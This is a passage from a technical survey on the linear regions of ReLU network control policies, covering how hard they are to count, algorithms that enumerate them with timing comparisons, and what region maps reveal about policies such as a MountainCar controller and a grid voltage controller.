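Some cells have many more facets than the average, and this seems to be common where the data are. Gaines and Bi examined networks trained on MNIST, on the CIFAR10 collection of small photographs and on California house prices. For the two image tasks, they analysed only the last layers, which take 5 and 10 inputs. The cells containing 10,000 training points tended to have more than 2d neighbours. For CIFAR10 and house prices, they could not list every cell and stopped the search after 8 million, so the comparison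 is with the cells reached first, which may not be typical. Still, explaining a policy's decision at a real observation may require more inequalities than the average suggests.

### How far apart cells are

Gaines and Bi also bound the number of facets one has to cross to get from any cell to any other. Suppose a network has L layers of at most m neurons each. A straight line between two inputs crosses each first-layer hyperplane at most once, so the first layer divides it into at most m + 1 pieces. On each piece the second-layer sums are affine, so each second-layer neuron switches at most once, and the line now has at most (m + 1)² pieces. After L layers it has at most (m + 1)ᴸ pieces.

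This bound doesn't depend on the number of inputs. For the 12-input policy, the bound is 65² = 4,225 crossings, so a short path connects any two cells even if there are 10¹⁶ of them. In the example network, the bound is 9 crossings, and the most distant cells are 3 crossings apart.

Measured distances are usually far below the bound. For four layers of 16 neurons, the bound is 83,521, and Gaines and Bi estimate the largest distance at between 71 and 82, depending on the number of inputs. These estimates are midpoints between an upper and a lower limit and can be too high. For one layer of 16 neurons, the estimates range from 19 to 23, but the exact value is 16 because a straight line crosses each hyperplane at most once.

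### Six definitions of a region

Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions of a region, and how hard it is to count a network's regions depends partly on which definition one uses. The table applies all six to the example network and to their six-neuron network from the second section, which computes max(−y, min(0, −x)).

| Definition | What counts as one region | Example network | Six-neuron network |
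|---|---|---|---|
| Activation region | All inputs with one activation pattern, even if the set is flat | 7 | 8 |
| Proper activation region | The same, but only if the set has an interior | 7 | 6 |
| Convex region | One piece of the smallest division into convex pieces that fit together side to side | 7 | 4 |
| Open connected region | A largest open connected set with one affine function | 5 | 3 |
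| Closed connected region | A largest connected set with one affine function, including any flat parts | 5 | 3 |
| Affine region | All inputs where one affine function is correct, connected or not | 5 | 3 |

The count never increases from one row to the next. The cells in the earlier sections are the proper activation regions, except for how their borders are treated.

### How hard it is to count

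For a network with one hidden layer, a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether there is more than one region under each of the six definitions. Under the first two there always is, since any neuron with nonzero weights makes two cells. Under the other four, the algorithm groups the neurons that share a hyperplane and checks whether their bends cancel, as they do in ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y) = y. The network has a single region under these four definitions exactly when all the bends cancel.

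Counting the regions exactly is #P-hard under all six definitions, even with one hidden layer. The formula at the start of this section is exact only for hyperplanes in general position, and the hard cases have special weights. For example, three neurons with the sums x1 − x2, x2 − x3 and x1 − x3 make one cell for each order of the three inputs. The formula gives eight cells, but there are only six, because no input satisfies x1 > x2, x2 > x3 and x3 > x1 at once, or the reverse. With many inputs and an arbitrary list of pairs to compare, counting the consistent combinations of comparisons is a known #P-hard problem. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the number of regions to within a polynomial factor is still open.

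If a network has two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether it has more than one region is NP-hard under the last four definitions. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every yes-or-no question whose "yes" answers a computer can check quickly. Wang proved this for networks whose depth grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs, and Stargalla and colleagues later showed that two hidden layers are enough.

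Deciding whether a network has more than one linear region is NP-hard. The proof turns a logical formula with n true/false variables into a network with n inputs. Each point whose coordinates are all 0 or 1 stands for an assignment of false and true to the variables, and the network's output can be positive only in small boxes around these points. For each clause of the formula that an assignment violates, the network subtracts a penalty large enough to keep the output at zero in that assignment's box. If no assignment makes the formula true, the output is zero everywhere and there is one region. Otherwise there are at least two. Deciding whether the network has a second region therefore decides whether the formula can be true, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

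A network with a third hidden layer can be built so that every satisfying assignment creates many regions. Such a network has either one region or at least 2ⁿ + 1, so it is NP-hard to estimate the number of regions even to within a factor slightly smaller than 2ⁿ + 1. This result also applies only to the last four definitions, so it doesn't rule out good estimates of the number of cells.

A program can count the cells of a network with N neurons by going through all 2ᴺ patterns, testing each with linear programs and keeping only a running total. This takes exponential time but only polynomial space. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting affine regions also takes only polynomial space, but it is not known whether even exponential time is enough to count closed connected regions.

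These are all worst-case results, and Stargalla and colleagues suggest that trained networks may be easier. The hard cases also need many inputs. If the number of inputs d and the number of layers L are fixed, the number of cells grows at most as nᴸᵈ, so a program can list them all in polynomial time. However, for two layers and 12 inputs, this bound is n²⁴.

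## How can all the cells be listed?

Recording the activation pattern at one input gives one cell, but a region map needs every cell in the domain box. Trying all 2ᴺ patterns of N neurons is feasible only for tiny networks. The policy with 128 neurons, for example, has 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible patterns. Practical algorithms therefore avoid most of the patterns that no input produces. Some split the domain box into smaller and smaller pieces, one neuron at a time, while others start in one cell and move from each cell to its neighbours.

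### Splitting the box neuron by neuron

Splitting starts with the whole domain box as a single piece and goes through the neurons in order, beginning with the first layer. For each neuron, the program does the following on every piece it has so far:

1. Compute the neuron's effective weights and bias, which are the same throughout the piece.
2. Check with linear programs (LPs) whether the piece contains points where the sum is positive and points where it is negative.
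3. If it contains both, cut the piece in two. Otherwise keep it whole and record the neuron's state.

After the last neuron, the pieces are the cells. Each comes with its activation pattern, from which the inequalities and the affine function follow.

In the example f(x) = ReLU(1 − ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2)), neuron 1 cuts the square [−2, 2]² in half, and neuron 2 cuts the halves into four quadrants. Neuron 3 then cuts every quadrant except the lower left in two, which gives the seven cells.

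*Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions* (Drammis, Berwick and colleagues, 2024) halves the number of LPs with an idea from an algorithm for ordinary hyperplanes. Each piece is stored with a witness, a point known to lie in it. The sign of the neuron's sum at the witness proves that one side is non-empty, so only the other side needs an LP. If that LP has a solution, the solution becomes the witness of the new piece. The example then takes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 LPs. Six of them find a new piece, and the seventh shows that neuron 3 can't be off in the lower left quadrant.

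Splitting can't miss a cell, because the pieces cover the whole box at every stage and the program discards only empty ones. This argument doesn't require general position or depend on how the cells are connected. For special weights, though, the LP should be the interior test, because a flat set can also satisfy the ≥ constraints that Drammis and colleagues use.

Splitting takes at most N × M LPs for a network with N neurons and M cells, because every piece contains at least one of the final cells, so there are never more pieces than cells. The actual number is usually lower because the early stages have few pieces. For 64 neurons in one layer and two inputs, splitting takes 43,744 LPs, about a third of the bound, to find the 2,081 cells. Finding the facets takes further LPs, because each cell still has a row for every neuron and the redundant rows have to be removed.

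Vincent and Schwager object that layer-by-layer methods must hold all intermediate polyhedra in memory and leave no usable result if a run stops early. Both objections hold if the program finishes one layer before it starts the next, but it can avoid these problems by following one piece through all the remaining neurons before it returns to the others. It then produces finished cells from the start and stores only the unfinished branches along its current path.

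### The same procedure as a decision tree

Splitting produces a decision tree. Each branching point tests the sign of one neuron's sum, and each leaf holds an affine function. Logemann and Veith's algorithm NN2EQCDT builds this tree from a network. Its name refers to an equivalent compressed decision tree. The tree gives the same output as the network for every input, and the algorithm compresses it by pruning empty branches with the emptiness LP.

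In the example, the root tests whether x1 is positive, and both branches then test whether x2 is positive. Three of the four resulting branches also test neuron 3. On the fourth, where x1 and x2 are both at most 0, neuron 3 is always on, so the branch ends in a leaf with the output 1. Pruning reduces the full tree from eight leaves and seven tests to seven leaves and six tests.

Pruning saves little here because the impossible pattern is only detected at the last neuron. In a larger network, an empty branch after k of N neurons rules out 2ᴺ⁻ᵏ patterns at once. With 128 neurons, one LP that finds a contradiction at the 20th removes 2¹⁰⁸ patterns.

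Finding an input's leaf in the tree is fast, because it takes at most one test per neuron. The tree can still be far larger than the network, because it has one leaf for every cell.

### Splitting in parallel

Different branches of the tree have no cells in common, so separate processors can work on them without communicating. Drammis and colleagues put every on/off list of the first layer into a queue. Each worker takes one list and checks with an LP whether any input in the domain produces it. If so, the worker splits the set of inputs that produce it with the neurons of the later layers and returns the patterns it finds to the main program, which only has to collect them.

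They tested this on networks that sort small images of handwritten characters into 15 classes. The networks had 196, 441 or 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 11, 13 or 15 neurons each. With 99 workers, the running time grew linearly with the number of cells. Adding two neurons to each layer increased both the number of cells and the running time about tenfold, while using larger images had a smaller effect. For the smallest networks, the parallel program was about 100 times faster than the serial one.

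The largest count was over 100 million cells. Drammis and colleagues believe no one had enumerated networks of this size before. They describe earlier exact work, including *Fast and Exact Enumeration of Deep Networks Partitions Regions* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2023), as limited to toy problems.

The tasks took very different amounts of time. For one network with 15 neurons per layer, the mean was 43 seconds and the standard deviation was 30 seconds. Tasks with many first-layer neurons on were slower because the second layer could cut the piece in more ways. Because the times vary so much, the workers take tasks from a shared queue instead of each getting a fixed share at the start. At 43 seconds each, the 32,768 tasks take about 16 days of computing, or four hours with 99 workers.

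These results are weak evidence about controllers, which usually have few inputs and wide layers. Testing every first-layer pattern makes sense for 15 neurons and 441 inputs, because nearly all 2¹⁵ patterns occur. For the 12-input policy with 64 neurons in its first layer, testing them all would take 1.8 × 10¹⁹ LPs before any splitting began. Drammis and colleagues sketch two remedies for networks with more first-layer neurons than inputs, one of which is to split neuron by neuron in the first layer too, but they implemented neither.

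### Walking across facets

Vincent and Schwager's Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM) needs only one cell to start from:

1. Run the network on an input in the interior of a cell and record the pattern.
2. Compute the cell's inequalities and affine function, and find the facets with redundancy LPs.
3. For each facet, work out the pattern on the other side. If it is new, add it to a waiting list.
4. Take the next pattern from the list and return to step 2. Stop when the list is empty.

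The table shows the walk through the example, starting at the input (0.5, −1) in cell 101. The program skips the sides of the square because crossing them would leave the domain.

| Cell | Cells across its facets | New ones |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 001, 111, 100 | 001, 111, 100 |
| 001 | 101, 011 | 011 |
| 111 | 011, 101, 110 | 110 |
| 100 | 101, 110 | none |
| 011 | 111, 001, 010 | 010 |
| 110 | 010, 100, 111 | none |
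| 010 | 110, 011 | none |

The seven cells have nine sides, and the walk checks each side once from each of the two cells that share it, for 18 crossings in total. Six of these lead to a new cell. Testing the neurons' rows alone for redundancy takes up to 20 LPs, while splitting takes seven, but the walk also finds every cell's facets and neighbours. Gaines and Bi run the same kind of search and record each crossing to build a graph of neighbouring cells, which they use to measure distances.

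The walk reaches every cell. If it missed one, we could draw a line segment from a point inside a found cell to a point inside the missed one. The segment stays within the domain because the domain is convex, and shifting its endpoints slightly makes it avoid all corners and other places where facets meet, so it passes from cell to cell only through the interiors of facets. At some point it must cross a facet from a found cell into one that was not found. This is impossible, because the program looks across every facet of every found cell and would have found the cell on the other side.

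The starting input must lie in the interior of a cell, because a point on a boundary can have a pattern that occurs only on a flat set. In Stargalla and colleagues' six-neuron network, two of the eight patterns are of this kind. A random starting point almost surely avoids this problem.

For almost all weights, exactly one neuron switches at a facet, so step 3 is simple. Xu and colleagues, like Gaines and Bi, flip one neuron at a time. Vincent and Schwager also handle several neurons that share a boundary. Their program finds the neurons whose row in the current cell matches the facet or is all zeros. From the first layer to the last, it recomputes each of these neurons' rows using the new states of the earlier neurons, then chooses the state that is correct on the far side of the facet. All other neurons keep their state.

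The network for max(0, x, y) from the second section shows the rule at work:

max(0, x, y) = ReLU(ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y) + ReLU(x − y)).

When an input crosses the horizontal axis downwards, the neurons with the sums y and −y both switch. To the left of the origin, the outer neuron's sum just above the axis is y, so its boundary is also the axis. The sum is still y with the first layer's new states, and y is now negative, so the outer neuron switches off too. To the right of the origin, the outer neuron's sum is x on both sides of the axis, so the neuron stays on.

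To keep track of the cells it has already found, a walk only has to store their patterns. For the 12-input policy, a pattern takes 16 bytes, while the inequalities for a cell with 24 facets take about 2,500. RPM can therefore write each finished cell to disk and keep only its pattern in memory. RPM also gives partial results from the beginning, so a search for an unsafe input can stop as soon as it finds one.

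For ordinary hyperplanes, the program doesn't need the list of patterns. Avis and Fukuda's reverse search, which Drammis and colleagues suggest for wide first layers, assigns one neighbour as the parent of each cell except the starting one. The program enters a cell only from its parent, so it never visits a cell twice.

### Subdividing edges

The method in *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision* (Berzins, 2023) tracks corners and edges instead of whole cells. It starts with the corners and edges of the domain box and handles one neuron at a time. It computes the neuron's sum at every corner and looks for edges whose two ends have opposite signs. No earlier neuron switches along an edge, so the sum is affine there. If the sum is s at one end and −t at the other, with s and t positive, it is zero a fraction s/(s + t) of the way from the first end to the second.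 The method puts a new corner there, which cuts the edge in two. It then adds a new edge across each two-dimensional face that the neuron's boundary crosses, connecting the two new corners on that face's border.

The example begins with four corners and four edges. Neuron 1 adds corners at (0, 2) and (0, −2) and an edge between them. Neuron 2 adds three corners along the horizontal axis and two edges connecting them, which makes nine corners and 12 edges. Neuron 3's sum is 1 at (0, −2) and −1 at (2, −2), so a new corner lies halfway between them, at (1, −2). The other new corners are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−2, 1), and three new edges join the four points into the bent boundary. The finished complex has 13 corners and 19 edges around the seven cells.

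The signs of a neuron's sum at a cell's corners determine whether the neuron cuts the cell, so no LP is needed. If the sum is at least 0 at every corner of a bounded cell, it is at least 0 throughout the cell, because an affine function has its minimum at a corner. So a neuron that cuts the cell has a positive sum at one corner and a negative sum at another, and the sum changes sign along an edge somewhere between them. The method therefore misses no cells if the domain is bounded. The arithmetic is the same for every corner and every edge, which suits a graphics processor.

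Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, call the method highly parallel but note that it produces corners, while their stability tests need inequalities. For almost all weights, the inequalities are not hard to recover from the corners. The signs at the corners determine each cell's pattern, the pattern gives the rows, and a neuron's row defines a facet of a cell exactly when the neuron's sum is zero at one of the cell's corners.

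A more serious limit is the number of corners, which doubles with each added input even before the first neuron makes a cut. The method therefore works best for networks with few inputs, such as those that describe a three-dimensional shape.

### Combining the tree with the walk

Hyperlyve, a program from Purdue University, uses a tree from layer to layer and a walk within each layer. Xu and colleagues had already used a layered search of this kind, and Yarbrough and colleagues combine it with RPM's way of crossing facets:

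1. Walk across facets through the cells that the first layer alone makes in the domain.
2. Treat each of these as a parent cell and hand it to any idle worker. Within the parent, the second layer's boundaries are ordinary hyperplanes.
3. Walk through the pieces that the second layer makes inside the parent, without crossing the parent's own sides.
4. Make each piece the parent for the next layer, and continue until the last one.

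In the example, the walk through the first layer finds the four quadrants. Neuron 3 then splits three of them into two cells each and leaves the fourth whole.

Every cell has only one parent, so two workers never find the same cell. Each walk therefore keeps its own list of patterns. Workers can start on second-layer pieces while the first-layer walk is still running.

When a walk crosses a facet, the program flips every neuron in the current layer whose boundary contains that facet, then looks for the largest ball in the resulting set. If the radius is at most a small threshold ε, it rejects the set. Otherwise it uses the ball's centre to find the facets without solving an LP for every row. With the centre as the new origin, each row takes the form a · x ≤ s with s positive, and the program turns it into the point a/s. The facets are the rows whose points are corners of the convex hull,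 the smallest convex set containing all these points.

For the triangle 111, the centre is (0.293, 0.293) and the three neuron rows become the points (−3.41, 0), (0, −3.41) and (2.41, 2.41). The square's row x1 ≤ 2 becomes (0.586, 0), which lies inside the triangle formed by the other three points, so the row is redundant.

Hyperlyve computes the hull with the program QHull, which also returns the cell's corners. This is fast with few inputs, but the worst-case running time for m rows and p inputs grows as m to the power ⌊p/2⌋, which is m⁴ for eight inputs and m⁶ for 12. Yarbrough and colleagues expect redundancy LPs with the bounding-box filter to work better as the number of inputs grows. The total computation also depends on the number of layers. If the first layer already makes all M cells, a network with L layers needs L × M of these computations, because each layer processes every cell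 again.

Yarbrough and colleagues' proof that their walk finds every cell has a gap. They assume that a cell sharing no facet with the found cells does not touch them at all. In the example, 101 and 011 share no facet but touch at the origin. The conclusion is still correct, because every parent cell is convex and so the line-segment argument works inside it.

The threshold ε is a practical weakness of the walk, because a chain of very thin cells, like the one in the third section, can prevent the walk from reaching the cells beyond it. Splitting with the same threshold would miss only the thin cells.

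### Many boundaries through one point

Yarbrough and colleagues built Hyperlyve for stability proofs, which use a network that is zero at a system's resting point and positive everywhere else. An affine function can't have such a minimum inside a cell, so the resting point has to be a corner. To guarantee this, they set all first-layer biases to zero, which makes every first-layer boundary pass through the origin. With three inputs, three boundaries in general position would have been enough to form a corner there, but in their experiments training was slower and less reliable when only that many passed through the origin.

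Such networks are degenerate, and Yarbrough and colleagues report that RPM returns an incorrect result for them. Their only explanation is that many hyperplanes meet at the origin. The theory behind RPM doesn't exclude these networks. Its rule for crossing a facet allows for shared boundaries, and the line-segment argument still holds because a segment can avoid the origin.

Rounding is a plausible cause. For example, the lines x1 = 0, x2 = 0 and x1 = x2 meet at the origin, and one of the cells they form is 0 ≤ x2 ≤ x1. The row −x1 ≤ 0 is redundant for this cell but touches it at the origin, so the largest value of −x1 in the redundancy test is exactly 0. If the solver returns 10⁻⁹ instead, the program treats the row as a facet and flips the neuron. The new pattern requires x1 ≤ 0, x2 ≥ 0 and x2 ≤ x1, which only the origin satisfies. A walk without an interior test would list this single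 point as a cell and continue from there.

Ties like this are common in such networks. Yarbrough and colleagues' network for the Lorenz system, a standard model with three variables, has 24 neurons in its first layer. If their 24 planes all pass through the origin and are otherwise in general position, they form 554 cells with about four facets each. The other 20 rows of a typical cell touch it only at the origin, so testing every row of every cell would produce about 11,000 exact ties in the first layer alone. Mistaking a redundant row for a facet does no harm in Hyperlyve, because the ball test then rejects the set on the other side.

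Flipping a single neuron can still work in the Lorenz network's first layer, where the boundaries share a point but not a whole facet. Gaines and Bi's theory excludes degenerate networks, but their program, Relucent, finished listing the cells of both Lyapunov networks in the comparison below.

### Measured times

Yarbrough and colleagues know of only two other programs, RPM and Relucent, that return exact inequalities for every cell. They ran all three on a 64-core processor with a limit of one hour per run. Most of the networks come from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for programs that verify neural networks. The times are in seconds.

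| Network | Inputs | Hidden layers | Cells | RPM | Relucent | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-Index | 1 | 5 of 128 | 236 | 2.7 | 105.2 | 4.6 |
| TaxiNet (runway taxiing) | 2 | 7 of 8 to 256 | 280,217 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | 77.6 |
| Lorenz Lyapunov function | 3 | 2 of 24 | 8,222 | wrong result | 19.8 | 4.8 |
| Stanford Bunny (3D shape) | 3 | 3 of 16 | 31,168 | 97.2 | 71.5 | 5.2 |
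| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 5 | 6 of 50 | 39,835 | 350.2 | 1,212.3 | 8.0 |
| SIS6 Lyapunov function | 6 | 3 of 8 | 284 | wrong result | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| LunarLander policy | 8 | 2 of 64 | 734 | 3.8 | 36.5 | 4.6 |
| Rejoin policy (aerospace) | 8 | 2 of 256 | 6,370,164 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | 940.2 |

Yarbrough and colleagues describe Hyperlyve as over 150 times faster than competing tools. That figure comes from comparing it with Relucent, the slower competitor, on ACAS Xu. On the same network, Hyperlyve is 44 times faster than RPM. On the three networks with fewer than 1,000 cells, one of the older programs is faster than Hyperlyve. Hyperlyve takes at least 4.6 seconds however few cells there are, which suggests a fixed overhead of about that long per run.

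Hyperlyve has a clear advantage on large networks, since it was the only program to finish TaxiNet and Rejoin within the hour. On Rejoin it found almost 6,800 cells per second. But there are no single-core times for Hyperlyve, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the algorithm and how much from using many cores.

The number of cells depends on the domain as well as the network. Yarbrough and colleagues don't give the domains behind these counts, but the domains are probably small. Hanin and Rolnick's informal estimate for a whole input space, Nᵈ/d!, gives 1.8 trillion cells for a network of the LunarLander policy's size, while the table lists 734. For ACAS Xu, the estimate is 20 billion and the table lists 39,835. The estimate is rough, especially for trained networks, but it is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of a billion. The 734 cells therefore probably cover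 only part of the policy's input space.

Shrinking the domain can make it feasible to list a large network's cells. If the cells are spread fairly evenly, halving the range of each of eight inputs cuts the number of cells by a factor of about 256. But at Hyperlyve's speed on Rejoin, listing the estimated 4 × 10¹⁶ cells of the 12-input policy would take about 190,000 years, and each cell would probably take longer because of the additional inputs.

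## What does a region map reveal about a policy?

A region map gives the exact law a policy follows in each cell. The LunarLander policy in the last section has 734 such laws, and a list of them explains little until someone turns it into a form people can read. Logemann and Veith tried this with two controllers, one for a toy car and one for the voltage in a simulated power grid.

### The mountain car

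In the MountainCar task, a car starts in a valley, and its engine is too weak to drive straight up the hill. It must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. The policy takes the car's position (between −1.2 and 0.6) and velocity (between −0.07 and 0.07) as input and outputs a force. Logemann and Veith trained the network by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error from rewards, and gave a reward only when the car reached the top.

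They converted the network into its exact decision tree and plotted the force as a surface over position and velocity, with one flat piece per cell. They then marked the states of one run on the surface. The run starts on a low piece, climbs a steep one and ends on high pieces, where the car collects its reward. So along this run the policy has two levels of force with a steep ramp between them. If the lower level is negative, this is the usual solution to the task, which is to push backwards and then forwards.

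When a policy has two inputs, you can draw the same surface by running the network on a fine grid of points, without computing any linear regions. Logemann and Veith chose the task so that readers could compare their method's results with the picture. The method is meant for policies with too many inputs to draw.

A neighbourhood graph represents the region map. Each node is a cell, drawn larger if the cell has a larger volume. An edge connects two neighbouring cells and is thicker the more the policy's linear laws in them differ. Magenta edges trace the run and are thicker where consecutive states crossed from one cell to the other more often. In the car's graph, the run starts at node 40, passes through node 2 on the lower level, crosses the steep node 26 and ends at the large node 19.

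Logemann and Veith use volume because a system can stay in a large cell for a long time under one law. But a cell can also be large because the system never enters it, so training did not divide it. Counting the states of a run that fall in each cell directly measures how much time the system spends there, and requires only one evaluation of the network per state.

### What the edges measure

To compare two laws, Logemann and Veith write each one as a vector of its gains followed by its constant. If the vectors are a and b, the distance between the laws is

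1 − |cos α|, where cos α = a · b / (‖a‖‖b‖).

It is 0 for parallel vectors and 1 for perpendicular ones.

This distance can be 0 for laws with opposite effects. In the system from the first section, where the next state is x + u, the law u = −x/2 halves the state at every step and brings the system to rest. The law u = x/2 multiplies the state by 1.5 each time, so it grows without limit. Their vectors are (−1/2, 0) and (1/2, 0), and the distance between them is 0. Logemann and Veith take the absolute value because a plane is the same whichever way its normal vector points, but the vector they use, (a, c), is not the normal of the plane u = a · x + c, which is (a, −1).

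The distance has other problems. The laws u = x and u = 100x also count as identical. A law that is zero everywhere has no direction, so the formula divides by zero, which would happen on three of the example network's seven cells. The distance also depends on where we place the input's zero. The laws u = x + 1 and u = −x + 1 have a distance of 1, but this becomes 0.55 if we measure the input as x + 1 instead of x.

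A better measure is the change in slope across the facet between two cells. Because the policy is continuous, both laws give the same action on the facet, so their difference is an affine function that is zero there. The gains can therefore differ only in the direction perpendicular to the facet, and the length of that difference is the change in slope. Between cells 101 and 111 of the example, the law changes from 1 − x1 to 1 − x1 − x2, so the gains differ by (0, −1) and the slope changes by 1. The change in slope is zero only if the two laws are the same, but it depends on the units of the inputs, as does the radius of the largest ball.

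The action of a continuous policy can't jump at a boundary between cells, because only its slope changes there. This conflicts with Logemann and Veith's claim that dissimilar laws in neighbouring cells mean a sudden change in control behaviour. The action changes quickly where a law is steep, as it does inside node 26. Within a cell, a step of length s changes each action by at most s times the length of that action's gain vector. Two neighbouring cells with the laws 50x and 51x would have a thin edge between them, although the action changes very fast in both. Colouring each node by its steepest gain would be more useful for finding abrupt behaviour.

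The graph also has too many edges, because the neighbour test links cells that touch only at a corner. In the example network, nine pairs of cells share a side, but the test links 15 pairs. The excess grows quickly with the number of inputs. With 12 inputs, 4,096 cells meet at an ordinary corner, and the test links all 8.4 million pairs of them, though only 24,576 pairs share a facet. A system almost never passes exactly through a corner, so nearly all of these edges represent transitions that don't happen.

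### How many cells does a run cross?

Logemann and Veith expect consecutive states to be close enough that a run moves from each cell to one of its neighbours. This depends on the size of the cells relative to a step, which *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cohan, Kim and colleagues, 2022) measured for simulated robots.

The experiments used four tasks in which a simulated body learns to run, walk or swim: HalfCheetah, Walker, Ant and Swimmer. Policies were trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, using 18 network shapes with 32 to 192 neurons and one to four hidden layers. Each training run lasted two million time steps and was repeated with five random seeds.

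To count cells, they connected consecutive states with straight segments and split each segment neuron by neuron, as one can split a box. This gives the exact number of transitions between cells, including transitions into cells that the segment crosses but where the policy never has to act. They divided this count by the path's length and the number of neurons to get a density.

For HalfCheetah, the counts reach tens of thousands per path. If a path is one standard episode of 1,000 steps, consecutive states are typically more than ten transitions apart. In a neighbourhood graph of such a policy, the magenta edges would mostly connect cells that aren't neighbours.

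The main aim was to find out how the cells change during training. One might expect them to become finer where the policy spends its time, since more cells allow more detailed control. Cohan and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- Along a fixed path, taken from the fully trained policy, the density rose by about 50 per cent during training.
- Along the path that the policy took at each stage of training, the number of transitions rose from near zero, but the density fell because the path grew even longer relative to that number.
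- Along paths with random actions, the density fell very slightly. By the end it was in the same range as along the trained policy's own path.
- Along random straight lines through the origin, the number of transitions stayed at roughly one per neuron.

We learn little from the last result about networks with one hidden layer, because an infinite line crosses each hyperplane exactly once unless the two are parallel. The result is informative for deeper networks, and it agrees with Hanin and Rolnick's results for classifiers. Density along the fixed path also depended mainly on the number of neurons, and was slightly higher in deeper networks.

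Cohan and colleagues conclude that a policy's complexity comes mostly from fine-tuning during training, not from a large increase in the number of regions around its path. The evidence supports this for regions counted along paths, but is weaker for regions per unit of volume. HalfCheetah has 17 inputs, so if the 50 per cent rise held in every direction around the path, the number of regions per unit of volume would grow almost a thousandfold.

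The pattern was similar in LunarLander, which has no repeating gait, and in the value networks, which estimate future reward. With a different algorithm, SAC, the density started high, dropped quickly and then rose as it did with PPO. Networks trained to copy an expert's actions had far fewer transitions, and their density didn't generally rise. Cohan and colleagues suggest that early, clumsy runs leave a pattern of cells that later training only adjusts, whereas a copying network is trained on good runs from the start. They also note that the networks' initial weights could explain the difference.

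Gaines and Bi later found that cells around training data tend to have more neighbours than average. This doesn't settle whether cells become finer where a policy operates, because a cell's number of neighbours is a different property from its size, and their networks weren't policies.

### A voltage controller with one law

The map in Logemann and Veith's second experiment was almost as small as possible. They used a standard medium-voltage test grid from CIGRE, an international association of power engineers. The grid's connection points, called buses, have solar panels and varying loads. Without a controller, the voltages eventually leave the allowed range of 0.8 to 1.2 times the nominal value, and the simulation switches the buses off.

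The policy takes the voltage at ten buses as input and controls one solar inverter, the device that feeds a panel's output into the grid. One of the policy's two outputs is for active power, which does useful work, and the other is for reactive power, which flows back and forth and affects the voltage. A tanh and a clipping step turn each output into a setpoint, and a last step adjusts the setpoints to what the inverter can deliver at that moment.

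The neighbourhood graph has two nodes, and almost all the simulated data fall into one of them. The policy therefore acts as a single affine law almost all the time. These are its weights:

| Bus | Active power | Reactive power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.006 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.009 | −0.010 |
| 5 | −0.005 | 0.019 |
| 6 | 0.001 | −0.010 |
| 7 | −0.004 | −0.001 |
| 8 | −0.006 | 0.007 |
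| 9 | 0.013 | −0.006 |
| 10 | 0.003 | −0.013 |
| 11 | −0.004 | 0.018 |
| Sum | 0.003 | 0.030 |

Logemann and Veith point out that the largest weight for reactive power belongs to bus 5, where the inverter is. They compare this to a well-known simple controller that sets an inverter's reactive power from the voltage at its own bus. The second-largest weight belongs to bus 2, which is close to the transformer that supplies the grid and so influences the other buses more strongly. They conclude that the policy has learned something about how the grid is connected.

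The weights are weak evidence for this. Bus 11 has the same weight as bus 2, and both are only 0.001 below bus 5. Logemann and Veith also say that the voltages at all the buses follow very similar curves. When inputs rise and fall together, the output depends almost entirely on the sum of the weights, so training does little to favor one bus over another. The differences between the weights may be mostly left over from their random starting values. Training several networks and checking whether bus 5 comes first each time would test this, but they report only one. It is also unclear which bus is the policy's own, because the text places the inverter at bus 5 but the plot of its setpoints is labelled bus 4, which has a weight of −0.010 for reactive power.

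The sums are more informative. If all ten voltages rise by 0.05, the output for reactive power rises by 0.0015 and the output for active power by 0.00015. The policy is close to a constant. In the plotted run of about a day and a half, the reactive setpoint stays between 0.735 and 0.743 megavars and the active setpoint between 1.8685 and 1.8688 megawatts.

The positive sum is also odd, because a controller that stabilises voltage usually supplies less reactive power when the voltage rises, and this one seems to supply more. Whether it does depends on the sign convention and on a scaling factor that Logemann and Veith don't give. An engineer who has the law can ask about this immediately, which is a good reason to compute it.

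The map covers only part of the possible inputs, because Logemann and Veith restricted it to the box spanned by the observed data. They acknowledge that the method still needs tests with more inputs and outputs and a larger range of observations.

### When the policy picks an action

If a policy picks the action with the highest score, its action can change abruptly inside a cell, even though the scores are continuous.

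Suppose we turn the example network into a policy with two actions, where action A scores f(x) and action B always scores 0.5. The policy changes action where f(x) = 0.5, which is the line x1 = 0.5 in cell 101, x1 + x2 = 0.5 in cell 111 and x2 = 0.5 in cell 011. No neuron changes state along these lines, so we have to cut each of the three cells in two to get pieces with a single action. This gives ten pieces in total. The policy takes action A on an area of 6.125 and action B on the rest of the square.

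*Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm that turns a policy into a decision tree with one action per leaf. The algorithm first splits the inputs by neuron. When no neuron can split a piece any further, it uses linear programs to check whether two different actions can have the highest score there. If they can, it splits the piece where their scores are equal. In the paper's illustration, the three actions' scores are 0.001, 0 and ReLU(x1). The only neuron switches at x1 = 0, but the policy changes from the first action to the third at x1 = 0.001 and never chooses the second.

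With k actions, each cell splits into at most k convex pieces, one per action. The piece for action i is the part of the cell where its score is at least as high as each of the other k − 1 scores, and these conditions are linear inequalities on the cell. The total number of pieces is therefore at most k times the number of cells. Many neighbouring pieces usually share an action, so a map of actions can be much simpler than the map of cells.

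The same applies to a neighbourhood graph. Its edges compare the laws for the scores, so a thick edge doesn't mean that the action changes there.

### Why this action and not another?

An operator trying to understand a strange decision may not need the whole map. They want to know why the policy chose that action and why it didn't choose another. Woods and colleagues answer both questions from the cells around the observation.

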